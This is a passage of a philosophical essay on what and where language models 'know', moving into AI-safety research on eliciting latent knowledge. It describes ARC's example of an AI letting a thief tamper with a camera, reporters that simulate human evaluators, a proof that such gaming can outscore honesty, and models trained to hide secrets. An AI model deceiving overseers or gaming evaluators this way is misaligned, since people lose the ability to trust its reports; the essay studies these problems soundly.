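Later in the same conversation, the manager asks the model to play an angry customer so that she can practise. The customer demands £80 in cash and knows nothing about any signature. The model may well use the rule to write his part, because his demand is supposed to conflict with it. The rule is then available to the conversation but not to the character.

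If the shop's software saves the rule in a file of notes, the system as a whole still has the rule overnight, when no conversation is running. A new conversation on Tuesday lacks it until the software copies the notes into the prompt. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a similar human case in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he uses the notebook as other people use their memories. If they are right, the shop's system could know the rule overnight.

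A rule of grammar is different, because the same weights are used in every conversation and for every character. It is less clear whether the weights know the rule when nobody is running them. On Davies's definition, a component has to help produce responses, and a file on a disk produces none. But the sleeping man still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, even though he isn't using that belief. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that weights hold only potential characters, whose minds exist only while a conversation brings them out. That is plausible for the angry customer but less so for grammar, which the customer and the polite assistant both use.

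### Is a conversation more than its text?

A conversation can contain more than the words on the screen. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives an example in which a Claude model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

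Beckmann and Butlin imagine that a different model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the text but not the plan, and might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They conclude that a conversation which switches models contains two minds, one after the other. Chalmers disagrees, arguing that we talk to a thread that can pass from one model to another, as long as each takes over the conversation so far.

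Both views deny that the knower is a piece of hardware. A company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little to make up a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for every word or piece of a word and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st step can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 channels in each of 80 layers, or 64,000 connections.

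Birch can reply that the same model can rebuild nearly identical stored results from the transcript, so they contain almost nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. But a state can be an important cause even if someone could work out its contents from other facts. Beckmann and Butlin showed this in a small experiment. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to present itself as a conscious being. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then altered some of the stored results from its earlier turns, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

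The experiment also gives some support to treating the character as a candidate for the knower. Beckmann and Butlin think that a model has a few stable characters, such as the helpful assistant, each corresponding to a region in the space of its possible internal states. They don't claim to know whether the mind, if there is one, is the running conversation or the character. Knowledge of what the user said ten minutes ago is better attributed to the conversation, because a new character keeps access to what the old one stored, while values are better attributed to the character, because they can change completely when the character does.

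### Real states or useful predictions?

Which candidate one chooses depends partly on what one thinks knowledge is. A realist takes it to be an internal state with the right causes and content. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect evidence that models have such states. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern activates for photographs and for descriptions in different languages, and it reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. The model's output was "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when researchers amplified the pattern and asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

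Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal pattern unites the many ways of referring to a thing, as with the bridge. It understands the state of the world when it connects such patterns into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan plays basketball. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a procedure that connects them. The network that learned to add modulo 113 made this change, and principled understanding is the level that matters most for knowledge of rules.

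Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that language models satisfy key conditions set by several leading theories of representation. The difficulty for realists is that a model may use several mechanisms for one task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Neither of its two paths was a rule for addition, and it is hard to say whether together they amount to one. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such parallel mechanisms make a model's understanding radically different from a person's.

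An interpretivist can attribute a belief to a system without finding an internal state that encodes it. Daniel Dennett held that we take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, and that if this works well enough, the thing really has those beliefs. His example was a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was true and useful to an opponent, although nothing in the program stated any such policy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise concludes that, on this view, an explicit representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

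The interpretivist can easily choose among the candidates by picking the one that gives accurate predictions. We can predict what happens in Monday's conversation by supposing that it contains the manager's rule, but our predictions would be wrong if we supposed the same of every conversation with the same weights.

But the method has trouble with rules. Davies's rule reader and memoriser pronounce all 125 strings alike, so the same beliefs predict both equally well. An interpretivist could distinguish them by also predicting what each would lose after an injury or relearn after a lesson. Those predictions would differ only because the internal causes differ, so relying on them means accepting most of what the realist claims.

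Models are also harder to interpret than people or animals. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a part in it. If a model playing an angry customer says that the shop owes him £80, we can't tell from that sentence alone whether anything believes it.

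A sceptic thinks that talk of belief is a mistake, or at best shorthand. *AI and World Models* (2026) says there are no beliefs inside a language model, and that people suppose otherwise because they instinctively see a mind in anything that can converse. A sceptic can still use the word "knowledge" for whatever engineers can extract. For instance, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether a model could give the code numbers of terms in medical and genetic catalogues, and counted it as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 randomly varied answers was correct.

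This definition doesn't require a belief in machine minds. It suits code numbers, which are hard to guess by luck, but it would be useless for yes-or-no questions, because 50 coin tosses will almost certainly give the right answer at least once. Other researchers use other definitions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared research on language models with the standard philosophical accounts of knowledge and found that the researchers used the concept inconsistently.

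In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires, so that disputes over this don't hold up other work. Chomsky meant "cognize" to end the argument about "know" in much the same way. Chalmers's convention is sensible, but we still have to decide which quasi-beliefs a model has.

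A more serious problem with the sceptic's definition is that what engineers can extract depends on how much computation the extraction method itself performs. A beginner who looks at a chessboard has all the information needed to determine whether White can force a win. A powerful computer could work out the answer from her description of the board, but it would be absurd to say that it had extracted her knowledge.

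### The diamond and the camera

This difference is central to a problem in AI safety. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses as its main example an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show and chooses actions that lead to good pictures. It can get a good picture by keeping the diamond safe, or by letting a thief take it and tamper with the camera. The picture is the same in both cases, but the system may have needed to represent the tampering to predict the picture.

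The engineers therefore want to train a reporter, a component added to the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward it only for answers they can check. ARC worries that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" reads the answer off the system's own representation of the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the camera. They give the same answers until somebody hacks the camera, when the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

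ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. The simulator must give the same answer for two situations that look identical on camera, whereas the translator can tell them apart. But sensitivity alone can't be the test, because a reporter could also give different answers based on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the thief wore gloves.

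The realist can make good sense of the problem. On this view, the system knows that the diamond has gone if it has a state with that content and the state guides its predictions. Researchers could in principle check this by changing the state and seeing whether the system then predicts that, say, a scale under the diamond will show its full weight. If the system contains only details from which a powerful reporter could calculate where the diamond is, the reporter has worked out the answer itself, as the computer did for the chess beginner. The answer might be just as useful to the diamond's owner, but the system wouldn't be reporting what it knows.

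An interpretivist would ask whether the system acts as if the diamond were gone. This helps if the system does something that would make sense only if the diamond were gone, such as blocking an inventory. Otherwise the interpretivist has little evidence. A sceptic would say that there is no hidden knowledge to be honest about, and that the engineers should just build the most accurate extractor they can. Even without talking about knowledge, the engineers would still face ARC's problem of how to tell an accurate extractor from a human simulator in cases nobody can check.

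### A proof about honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of how things in its environment cause one another, with a probability for each possibility. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable. If a weather program gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, its honest answer is "sunshine", even if it is raining.

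Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that engineers could make an agent honest by rewarding correct answers, but the difficulty is with cases that training doesn't cover.

Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer is right about all 1,000 training examples, a model that reports real faults and a model that predicts the engineer's verdicts both score 1,000. Their answers differ only later, on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training.

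If the engineer's mistakes are predictable, the simulator can even outscore the honest model. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, and 20 of the 1,000 examples contain it, the honest model scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that does as well as possible is a simulator.

The paper's title overstates its result. The proof shows that training based only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, though such training may still produce it. Real training methods also favour some successful solutions over others, and they might happen to favour the translator. The proof doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to give feedback.

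They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. ARC regards translating between an AI system's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. If the system has no concept of a diamond and sorts the contents of the vault in some quite different way, it isn't clear what an honest answer to the owner's question would be. A similar problem arises with c-command, where speakers seem to lack the concepts that their supposed knowledge requires.

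### Hidden facts and second characters

The problem remains unsolved, but researchers have got better at extracting facts they already know a model contains. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they know it when asked. One has a secret word, "gold", and another acts on the user's gender. Several methods, including some that inspect the models' internal states, substantially improved an investigator's chances of finding the secret.

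*MechELK* (2026) locates internal states that seem to carry a fact, intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations, and then gets the model to state the fact in its answers. The intervention matters because a probe alone might compute the fact itself rather than read it from the model. The paper reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's ordinary answer was wrong or evasive.

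*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second character within the same model to reveal what the first one doesn't. Among the candidates for the knower, the running conversation holds the information, and the method looks for a character that will report it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that engineers can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. The proof by Friedl and colleagues suggests caution here, since no ideal evaluator marks the answers in training and the model might extrapolate in more than one way.

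Somebody can check the answers in research like this, but nobody can in the case of the diamond, so the engineers would have to trust that a method that works on known facts also works on unknown ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To keep the probe from merely learning which answer the model was supposed to give, they included examples in which a user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers.

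The probe worked until the researchers gave the model a long conversation about whether it was conscious. The probe's readings then reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious feelings), so it classed as true the answer it had previously classed as false. Its readings for general science questions stayed much the same. The reversal happened even when the model was only reading a conversation written by others. A text clearly presented as a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect.

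One explanation is that the probe reads what the current character takes to be true. If so, an engineer can't use it to find out what the model knows apart from any character, and for some questions there may be no such knowledge. Beckmann and Butlin mention other experiments in which models convincingly played historical figures while the models' representations of truth stayed largely intact. A model playing Charles Darwin may therefore still represent the facts of modern biology as true, but a long enough conversation about its own consciousness may change its earlier answer.
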